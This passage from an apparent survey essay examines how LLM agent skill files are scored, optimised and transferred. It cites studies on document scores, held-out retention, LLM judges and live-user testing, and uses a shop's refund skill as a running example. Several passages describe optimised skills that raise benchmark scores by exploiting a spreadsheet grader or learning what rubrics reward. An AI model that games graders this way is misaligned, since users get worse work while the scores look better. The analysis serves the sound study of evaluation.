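*SkillCT* gives each of 4,098 public skills an overall score, the average of nine dimensions. Three are calculated from the text with formulas. Four are based on language models' responses, and one of these measures whether different models plan the same steps. Two are ratings made with human help. Because the full assessment is expensive, *SkillCT* also has a quick version that doesn't run the skill. It calculates the three text scores and estimates the other six from the scores of the eight most similar skills in its collection.

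An optimiser then revised 700 skills to raise their overall scores. The average score rose from 0.806 to 0.851, and the task success rate of two models rose from 89.6% to 96.0%. The agents also needed 6.3 steps instead of 7.9.

| Dimensions | Full assessment | Quick version | Average change after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three text scores | Formulas | Formulas | +0.088 |
| Four behaviour scores | Models' responses | Estimates from similar skills | +0.021 |
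| Two ratings | Human-assisted | Estimates from similar skills | +0.028 |

About two-thirds of the total increase came from the three text scores. The paper does not state whether the revised skills were scored with the quick version or the full assessment, but the starting scores suggest the quick version. For example, the original skills averaged 0.961 for handling requests outside their scope, which is closer to the 0.964 that the quick version gave in a separate sample than to the full assessment's 0.916. If the optimiser used the quick version, a revised skill could gain marks for stable behaviour just because its wording had become more like that of skills that behaved stably. The quick estimates are also rough, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.67 with the full assessment.

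Another difficulty is that *SkillCT* writes a request for each skill from the skill's own description and instructions. It doesn't describe a separate set of tasks for testing the revised skills, or a method for deciding whether an agent succeeded. The 6.4-point rise may therefore show that the revised skills are better at the jobs they describe, but it isn't evidence about requests from real users.

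*SkillCT* also had no control group of skills revised without the scores. In *SkillEval*'s experiment, ordinary revision produced two-thirds of the gain, so a similar share of *SkillCT*'s improvement might have occurred without the scores.

Someone could easily raise a skill's score under these formulas without improving the skill. The structural completeness formula awards up to 20 points for 13 features and divides the total by 20. It gives 1.5 points for having at least two sections, 2 for information about a workflow and 1.5 for information about errors. If the manager added the headings "Workflow" and "Error handling" to the refund skill, with "Handle errors appropriately" under the second, the score could rise by 0.25, but the skill would still lack instructions for when the order system is down.

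### Two document scores that disagree

Kevin and colleagues scored 145 skills from their text in two ways. A program applied about fifty rules in four categories, starting each category at 100 and deducting points for each fault. Correctness of the file counted for 35% of the total, ease of discovery and reliability for 25% each, and efficiency for 15%. A judge also marked each skill on nine criteria, such as clear instructions, good examples and a well-defined scope, and on a tenth criterion if the skill came with scripts or reference files.

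The rank correlation between the rule-based score and the judge's score was only 0.14. Both scores rate the document, so the low correlation between them doesn't show that either fails to predict task success. The rules might detect missing files while the judge detects vague instructions, and both faults could matter. Even with a correlation this low, each score could in principle have a correlation of up to 0.75 with task success. The low figure does show that the two tests measure different things as "document quality", so a team can't substitute one for the other.

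In the direct test, on 62 skills, both scores had a rank correlation of about zero with lift. The test used the composite measure of lift, which includes process marks as well as outcomes, so it doesn't show exactly how the scores relate to task success.

*SkillGenBench* (2026), another comparison, measured success mostly with programs. It used five methods and six language models to generate skills from code repositories and documents. A program scored the skills' text from 0 to 100, and one agent then tried 187 tasks using the skills. The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

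| Source of the skill | Document score | Code tasks solved | Document tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillNet | 59.1 | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| SkillCreator | 54.0 | 12.2% | 22.9% |
| EvoSkill | 50.0 | 10.8% | 23.2% |
| Simple prompt | 49.8 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| SkillSeekers | 44.6 | 14.4% | 25.0% |
| No skill | n/a | 13.8% | 23.4% |

SkillSeekers had the lowest document score but did best on both kinds of task, and it was the only method that did better than using no skill. It lost marks for leaving out procedures and task constraints, but scored well for its ties to the source material. However, the differences in success are small, and five methods are too few to show that document scores are misleading in general.

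In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, five models wrote skills from records of agents' earlier attempts, and the researchers measured how much each skill changed the results on other tasks. GPT-5.4 then read pairs of skills for the same agent and type of work, and chose the one it expected to perform better. It was right on 46.4% of 151 pairs, about the same as guessing. When the two skills' effects differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time.

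The second result is striking because these should have been the easiest pairs. There may have been as few as 19 of them, and some skills probably appeared in more than one pair, so the exact figure is uncertain. The result may be because general advice can read well but leave out a fact the agent needs. In one pair of spreadsheet skills, the better skill warned that the software might not evaluate formulas and told the agent to calculate the values first, while the worse one gave general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding".

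### The effect of a narrow range

Part of the conflict between these results comes from how much the skills differ. Suppose each extra point of document score adds half a point to the pass rate, and everything else that affects the pass rate has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the document scores have a standard deviation of σ, then:

correlation = 0.5σ ÷ √((0.5σ)² + 10²)

| Standard deviation of document scores | Correlation with pass rate |
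|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.83 |

Each point of document score corresponds to the same difference in task success in every row. The correlation rises because quality accounts for a larger share of the variation in task success when the skills span a wider range of quality.

*SkillEval* deliberately included very weak skills, so its scores covered a wide range. Scores for ordinary skills seem to vary much less. The rule-based scores of Kevin and colleagues' 145 skills averaged 79.2, with a standard deviation of 4.9. In *SkillCT*'s collection, half the overall scores fell between 0.776 and 0.834. Scores in *SkillCenter* average 3.91 out of 5, and the averages for its sources lie between 3.39 and 4.21.

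In the invented example, a standard deviation of 4.9 gives a correlation of 0.24, just above the upper end of the margin of error for the rule-based score. A weak but real connection could therefore have gone undetected among those 62 skills. Even so, a low correlation in a narrow range is the relevant figure for the manager, who has to choose between similar versions of one skill.

Some checks give nearly the same result for every skill. In Kevin and colleagues' sample, 99.3% of skills failed to declare their tools in the header. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* cites a study that found defects in 91.8% of 138,133 skills. If nearly every skill has a fault, finding one is little help in predicting which skill will work better. Chen, Wang and colleagues' 11,530 prompts may have had the opposite problem, since most were probably fairly clear.

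The results themselves can also vary too little for any document score to predict the differences reliably. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compared four kinds of skill content with no skill, and all five conditions had pass rates between 67.3% and 68.5%. But this cannot explain why GPT-5.4 usually chose the worse skill when the difference in lift was large. Its choices must have depended on something in the text that didn't help the agents.

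### Ranking skills and knowing whether they help

A document score can rank skills correctly without showing whether any of them is worth installing. Suppose three versions of the refund skill have document scores of 60, 75 and 90, and change the pass rate by −10, −5 and −1 points. The correlation between score and change is above 0.99, but the shop would do better without any of them. To set a pass mark for document scores, the manager needs to know the score at which lift becomes positive, and that score can change with the agent. When Kevin and colleagues gave one harness a stronger model, results without the skills improved sharply and lift shrank, although the skills' text stayed the same.

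The same text can help one agent and harm another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested the skills supplied with 87 tasks on nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of the tasks, the skills raised the pass rate for some combinations and lowered it for others. *SkillEval* found more agreement when it compared 18 combinations on pairs of tasks whose gains differed by at least a third of the scale. On average, two combinations put the tasks in the same order 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

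A skill's benefit also depends on the task. *SkillEval* found that the gain in pass rate from one spreadsheet skill differed by up to 66.7 points between tasks, with almost no gain on some. A score based only on the skill's text is the same for every task, so it cannot predict these differences.

### Document scores based on results or on the task

These limits apply less to a document score whose criteria come from measured results. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* used a model to compare skills that had performed very differently, and kept the three criteria that best matched the results. They favour a skill that explains why agents fail, gives specific steps, and forbids particular risky actions. With these criteria, GPT-5.4 chose the better skill in 73.8% of the 151 pairs, up from 46.4%. The 73.8% is probably too high, because the paper used the same collection of pairs to choose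 the criteria.

The models that write skills were also given the criteria, which is a stronger test because it produced new skills. Average results improved by 1.55 points compared with the ordinary instructions, with gains in all nine combinations of agent and type of work. GPT-5.4's generic list of qualities, which included clarity, completeness and formatting, lowered results by 0.59 points. The improvement is small, and the original comparisons came from the same types of work, so the criteria may not suit a refund skill. The manager could derive local criteria by comparing versions of the skill that did well on real emails with versions that did badly.

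A score can also take the task into account. Cheng and colleagues split 23 tasks into basic operations and checked how well each of several candidate skills supported them. Choosing skills this way instead of by general relevance raised pass rates by 4.35 to 5.80 points across three agents, or about one more task out of 23 for each agent. For the refund skill, this might mean checking whether the instructions support looking up an order, applying the policy and replying to the customer.

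Checking a skill's text could remove a skill with a missing step before anyone pays to run it. The check would be less useful to an optimiser, which usually chooses between two versions that support the same operations and differ by a sentence. A judge that ranks finished skills well can still be poor at assessing single edits, so the manager would have to run both versions to compare them.

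## Whether gains last on new tasks, other models and real users

Running both versions of the refund skill shows the support manager which one does better on the test emails. That result may not hold for next month's emails, which will be different, or for another model if the shop switches. Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that customers get better service.

### How much of a gain carries over to new tasks

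*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared six ways of producing a skill. In one, a model wrote the skill once and never changed it. The other five, which include GEPA and SkillOpt, used the results of practice tasks to write and revise the skill over as many as 20 rounds. All six used the same model (Qwen3-Coder-480B), agent and tasks. The six benchmarks covered spreadsheets, software bugs, scientific visualisation, health questions, and data analysis for clinical trials and for bioinformatics. The test tasks were new but of the same kind as the practice tasks, such as other spreadsheets.

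The researchers define retention, in percentage points, as follows:

training gain = training score with the skill − training score without it

test gain = test score with the skill − test score without it

retention = test gain − training gain

Subtracting the scores without a skill accounts for test tasks being harder than training tasks. On spreadsheets, the agent solved 42.5% of the training tasks and 27.5% of the test tasks without a skill, and 67.5% and 40.0% with SkillOpt's skill. The skill therefore added 25 points on the training tasks and 12.5 on the test tasks, which gives a retention of −12.5. The table shows all six methods on spreadsheets.

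| Method | Training gain | Test gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill written once | 10.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| SkillGen | 12.5 | 5.0 | −7.5 |
| Trace2Skill | 12.5 | 10.0 | −2.5 |
| SkillOpt | 25.0 | 12.5 | −12.5 |
| EvoSkill | 17.5 | 2.5 | −15.0 |
| GEPA | 5.0 | −7.5 | −12.5 |

Six methods on six benchmarks gave 36 results, of which 21 showed a gain in training. Of these, 5 kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. The average gain was 8.4 points in training and 4.5 on the test tasks. Ten of the 36 test scores were lower than the score with no skill.

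Chance would produce some of this shrinkage, since some skills scored well in training partly by luck. The counts are also rough because the test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks each. Of the five skills that kept their whole gain, four retained gains of only 0.1 to 0.4 points, and the fifth gained a single task out of 17. The count includes the fifth skill, from EvoSkill, twice because one training run covered two kinds of data analysis. It kept its whole gain on clinical trials but none of it on bioinformatics.

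### How a fix becomes a rule for every task

The skills that transferred poorly to new tasks often contained a fix for one training task, written as a rule for all tasks. In one data analysis run, SkillOpt's skill instructed the agent to create summary files "when required". An edit in round nine instructed it to "always" create one, for all tasks. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5, each a change of two tasks out of 40. An earlier edit in the same run, which added general checks such as counting the output's rows and columns, raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10. An optimiser that ranked edits only by training score would have ranked the harmful edit higher.

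The refund skill could go wrong in the same way. If the agent fails on two practice emails about damaged goods, the optimiser might add "Always ask for a photo of the damage". The agent would then ask for a photo from a customer who had paid twice for an undamaged kettle.

Piao and colleagues give examples of this pattern but don't count how often it occurs. Their method, GSO, is designed to avoid it by keeping only a general guide to writing skills. Before each task, the model uses the guide to write a skill for that task, and it discards the skill afterwards. GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. But GSO also checks its output and may retry once, which the other methods do not, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from writing a new skill each time.

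### Judging finished skills and single edits

A judge can often predict which finished skill will do better. Piao and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol score each skill from its text alone. Describing a reusable procedure instead of hard-coding details of particular tasks counted for 30% of the score. Specifying when its rules apply, being easy to act on and covering possible failures counted for 20% each, and clarity and brevity together counted for 10%. Among the 126 pairs of skills for the same benchmark, the skill the judge scored higher also had the higher test score in 108 (86%). Of the other 18 pairs, 10 tied on the test and the order was reversed in 8.

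This is much better than the near-zero correlation between document scores and skill lift that Kevin and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the judge's questions target faults these optimisers tend to produce. Another is that both skills in a pair are for the same tasks, so differences between tasks cannot obscure the result.

The 126 pairs are far from independent, though, because they come from seven documents per benchmark, and the two kinds of data analysis used the same seven. Each set of seven included GSO's guide, which had the best test score on every benchmark. If the judge also ranked that guide first on every benchmark, the guide accounts for 36 of the correct pairs, and the judge was right on 72 of the other 90, or 80%. On spreadsheets, the judge was right on only 13 of 21 pairs.

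The judge did much worse on single edits. For each of 45 proposed edits, it estimated the chances that the edit would fix a task and that it would break one. The researchers combined these into a forecast, giving a broken task twice the weight of a fixed one, and compared it with the actual change in the test score. The rank correlation was 0.39 for 21 spreadsheet edits, which could be due to chance, and about zero for 24 data analysis edits. The judge expected both of SkillOpt's edits described above to do harm and was right about one. A single edit may change the result on only one or two test tasks, so even a very good judge would struggle to predict its effect.

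### Rubric scores on unseen medical specialties

Programs checked the agent's work on most of these benchmarks. HealthBench is closer to the refund skill because its scores come from physicians' rubrics. The 40 test questions covered medical specialties that did not appear in training. All six skills raised the score, from 23.9% with no skill to between 28.6% and 32.4%. Retention ranged from −2.0 to +0.4 points, which is much better than on spreadsheets.

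A skill could raise scores across specialties by teaching good habits for answering health questions, which may well apply to all of them. It could also raise scores by teaching the model what the rubrics reward, because the same kind of rubric scored both the training and the test answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training study, HealthBench scores rose even though judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers to medical questions. The result for skills therefore shows that rubric gains can carry over to new specialties, but not that physicians or patients would prefer the new answers.

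### Moving a skill to another model or harness

Microsoft introduced SkillOpt in May 2026 as a way to produce short skills that people can reuse elsewhere. With its usual settings, it works as follows:

1. The agent tries 40 practice tasks with the current skill.
2. A second model reads the logs in groups of eight, with successes and failures in separate groups, and proposes additions, deletions and replacements.
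3. The second model ranks the proposals, and SkillOpt applies at most four of them.
4. The edited skill replaces the old one only if it scores higher on selection tasks. SkillOpt keeps a record of rejected edits so that the second model can avoid repeating them.
5. After each full pass through the practice tasks, the second model compares the old and new skills on the same 20 tasks. It then writes longer-term advice in a part of the file that ordinary edits cannot change.

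On held-out tasks from six benchmarks, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.8% with no skill, about 74% with skills written by people, and 82.3% with SkillOpt's skills. More than half of the lead over the human-written skills came from one set of maths questions. The final skills were under 2,000 tokens long and took only one to four accepted edits. SkillOpt matched or beat every rival in all 52 of Microsoft's comparisons, but in Piao and colleagues' tests it led the six existing methods on only two of the six benchmarks.

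Microsoft then tested finished skills on smaller models and in other harnesses. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, along with the same paper's results for human-written skills.

| Skill made for | Used with | Tasks | No skill | Human-written skill | Moved skill | Skill made for the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
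| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5 | 41.8 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Maths | 14.7 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | Maths | 23.2 | 16.8 | 28.8 | 27.2 |
| Codex | Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 22.1 | 37.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Claude Code | Codex | Spreadsheets | 27.5 | 50.7 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Codex | Claude Code | Maths | 40.8 | 44.0 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Claude Code | Codex | Maths | 35.2 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 78.4 |

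Microsoft measures transfer by comparing a moved skill with no skill, and all eight moved skills did better. But the human-written skill did better than the moved one in four cases. A skill for one set of olympiad problems also raised scores on another set by 1.3 to 3.7 points.

The large gains on spreadsheets partly reflect how the benchmark is graded. Its grader reads the values in the cells, and an agent's software can save a formula without calculating it. SkillOpt's skill therefore tells the agent to write calculated values, even if the request mentions formulas. This advice works in any harness, which helps to explain why the skill transferred so well. But someone who asks for a formula probably wants the result to update when the data changes, so the skill could give them a worse spreadsheet.

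### Starting from a decent skill

Doing better than no skill means little if a person could write a decent skill in an afternoon. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore started GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam from the same public, hand-written skill, which tells the agent to check its work before claiming to have finished. They tested two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, on long tasks: solving problems in a computer terminal, serving simulated customers and running business workflows. Two of the 18 runs returned the original skill unchanged, leaving 16 learned skills.

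On the test tasks, these 16 skills scored an average of 0.1 points higher than the original. The average change was −1.4 points with DeepSeek and +1.6 with Luna. Luna's scores rose by 4.2 to 6.4 points on business workflows but fell by about as much on customer service.

The original skill already beat no skill in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, with an average gain of 4.5 points over all six. Comparing the learned skills only with no skill would therefore have made them look useful, although the original supplied nearly all of the benefit. When the researchers started from a skill of only three words, SkillOpt and GEPA raised Luna's score on business workflows by more than 18 points, but only to about the level they had reached from the hand-written skill. An optimiser may be good at supplying a missing basic procedure but much worse at improving one that already works.

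This doesn't fully explain why SkillOpt did better than human-written skills in Microsoft's tests. Many of Microsoft's tasks were shorter, and one of its benchmarks had 140 selection tasks. Zhou and colleagues used at most 30, which made their results more subject to chance. With DeepSeek, the reported gains from SkillOpt and GEPA were 3 to 17 points on their selection tasks. Zhou and colleagues simulated the same acceptance rules with candidates identical to the original skill, so any gain was due to chance. Depending on the run, 56% to 94% of simulations produced a gain at least as large as the reported one. Accepting edits only if they won again in a second test would have reduced the share of useless edits accepted from 24–41% to 6–17%.

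The learned skills also made the agents read about 16% more input tokens. Of 97 edits, 91 made the skill longer. With DeepSeek, half of the added rules told the agent to check its work again, and none told it to read less. The agent obeyed by taking more turns, and the harness re-sends the whole conversation at every turn. If each of *R* turns starts with *F* tokens of fixed instructions and adds *h* tokens to the conversation, the total is:

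input tokens = R × F + h × R × (R − 1) ÷ 2

With 10,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 new tokens per turn, 20 turns use 390,000 input tokens and 22 turns use 451,000. The 10% increase in turns raises input by about 16%, though discounts for repeated text may keep the cost from rising as much.

Nine tests used learned skills on the other model or on another benchmark. In one test, the learned skill scored 1.9 points higher than the original hand-written skill, and in the other eight it scored 2.5 to 9.3 points lower. Most of the learned skills' extra cost remained after the transfer. Microsoft's more encouraging transfer results compared learned skills with having no skill, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

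### Skills written with and without test results

*SkillsBench* compares skills written by people with skills that agents write for themselves. Li and colleagues found that the human-written skills raised the pass rate for all 18 combinations of model and harness, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. In three of these combinations, the agent also attempted the tasks using only skills it had written itself with Anthropic's skill-creator. Those skills lowered its pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skill, while the human-written skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Possible reasons, based on the logs, are that some agents never opened the skills they had written, that writing them took effort away from the task, and that some of the advice was confidently wrong.

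Feedback from tests seems to make a large difference. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows a meta-skill, a skill for improving other skills. The agent reads the logs of practice runs, works out what went wrong and writes up to four revised skills, and a separate agent reviews each one. The first agent had earlier used the same procedure to improve the meta-skill itself. The table shows the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna.

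| Source of the skill | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before the task | 42.9% |
| Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ with the improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

Skill∞ also did better than the human-written skills by 5.3 points with another model and by 3.6 points in another harness. The human-written skills were still ahead in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

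The comparison is not entirely fair to the human skill writers. Skill∞'s agent could read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks, and it produced a separate skill for each of the 83 test tasks. Tao and colleagues don't report how similar the practice and test tasks were. SkillsBench rejects human-written skills that contain task-specific file paths, but the example command in one of Skill∞'s skills includes exact paths, with an instruction to replace them. The results show that optimisation with good feedback can produce very effective skills for known tasks, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so for tasks nobody anticipated.

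### Relevant skills that do harm

Many harmful skills look suitable for the job. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SkillsBench and *SWE-Skills-Bench* with no skill and with different skills, including similar ones from two public websites. They looked for tasks that the agent failed with one skill but passed with another or with none. They also looked for tasks that it passed either way, but where one skill increased both tokens and time and more than doubled at least one of them.

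They collected 125 failures and 182 cases of extra cost. In 86 of the failures, the skill led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. In another 24, the agent put its output in the wrong place. Unnecessary procedure caused 114 of the 182 cases of extra cost, most often because the skill required too much checking. This fits with the extra turns Zhou and colleagues found. Checking can also help, as it did with SkillOpt's edit about rows and columns.

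Dong and colleagues searched for cases of harm among thousands of possible comparisons, so these figures are not failure rates. In 87 of the 125 failures, the successful run used another skill, so the agent might also have failed with no skill. Chance could also explain some of the failures. If an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without a skill, a pair of runs will show a failure with the skill and a success without it 21% of the time. The researchers inspected each case by hand and removed doubtful ones, which reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it.

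A skill that works for its author may also fail on someone else's computer. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) lists reasons including assumptions about the local environment, weak descriptions and conflicts with the agent's other instructions. Liu and colleagues showed that even a good public skill may not help much if the agent has to find it first.

### Evidence from people

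Most of the optimisers in these studies raised task scores, such as the share of tests passed, rather than rubric scores. There is much less evidence on rubric scores, which includes the HealthBench result, the gains on Swiss law questions under a second judge, and Wahi's gain of two out of 19 held-out cases. A team that optimises against a judge faces the same problems of chance and narrow rules as well as the judge's errors, so its gains may carry over less well than those in the studies with programmatic tests.

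A judge can agree fairly well with people and still be poor at choosing between answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data. When Landesberg compared only answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. The measure that matters for choosing is recovery:

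recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) ÷ (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

Recovery was only 21%, and the judge chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. One reason is that the judge used only about 20 different scores, so about two-thirds of the pairs of answers tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%. The improvement was less reliable with four answers.

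The manager could easily get a similar false impression. If the judge gives high marks to replies to easy emails and low marks to replies to hard ones, its scores will agree with those of the shop's staff. But that agreement doesn't show that the judge can pick the better of two replies to the same email, which is the comparison an optimiser relies on. Averaging over many emails reduces only the effect of the judge's random mistakes.

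*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which the correlation between LLM judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The experts were not patients or other users of the systems, and Landesberg's reference scores did not come from live users either.

*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from actual use, though nobody was optimising a skill. The researchers randomly assigned students on a robotics course to one of two AI tutors based on GPT-5. One tutor checked whether each prompt was clear, specific and aimed at learning, and made students improve weak prompts before answering. The other replied with questions to make them think.

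By the third lab session, which 66 students attended, the two groups did about equally well on the programming tasks. The researchers also grouped the students by how they wrote their prompts. For example, 14 students mostly asked for code in low-quality prompts, and 33 asked for code in high-quality ones. Task performance showed no statistically significant differences between these prompting groups, but the eight students who wrote high-quality prompts mainly to understand the material learned more than average, as measured by tests before and after the session.

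This result is a reason not to assume that a clearer prompt will lead to better work by the person who uses it. It does not show that good prompts are useless, because the groups were small, students chose their own way of prompting, and the scores measured the students' work and not just the model's answers.

The students' opinions were also a poor guide to how much they learned. They rated the tutor that improved their prompts as more helpful for learning, but those who used the questioning tutor improved more in the third session. However, those students had started the session with lower scores, so they had more room to improve. Brender and colleagues suggest that the tutor that improved prompts seemed better because it required less effort. Students pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged.

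None of the optimisation studies in this section tested old and new skills on live user requests. The shop could do this by randomly assigning incoming emails to the old or new refund skill and checking whether each customer got the correct refund. If the old skill is right 70% of the time and the new one 75%, the manager would need about 1,250 emails per skill for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The manager could also ask customers to rate the replies, but should keep those ratings separate from the count of correct refunds, because a customer who wrongly receives £60 will probably be happy with the reply.
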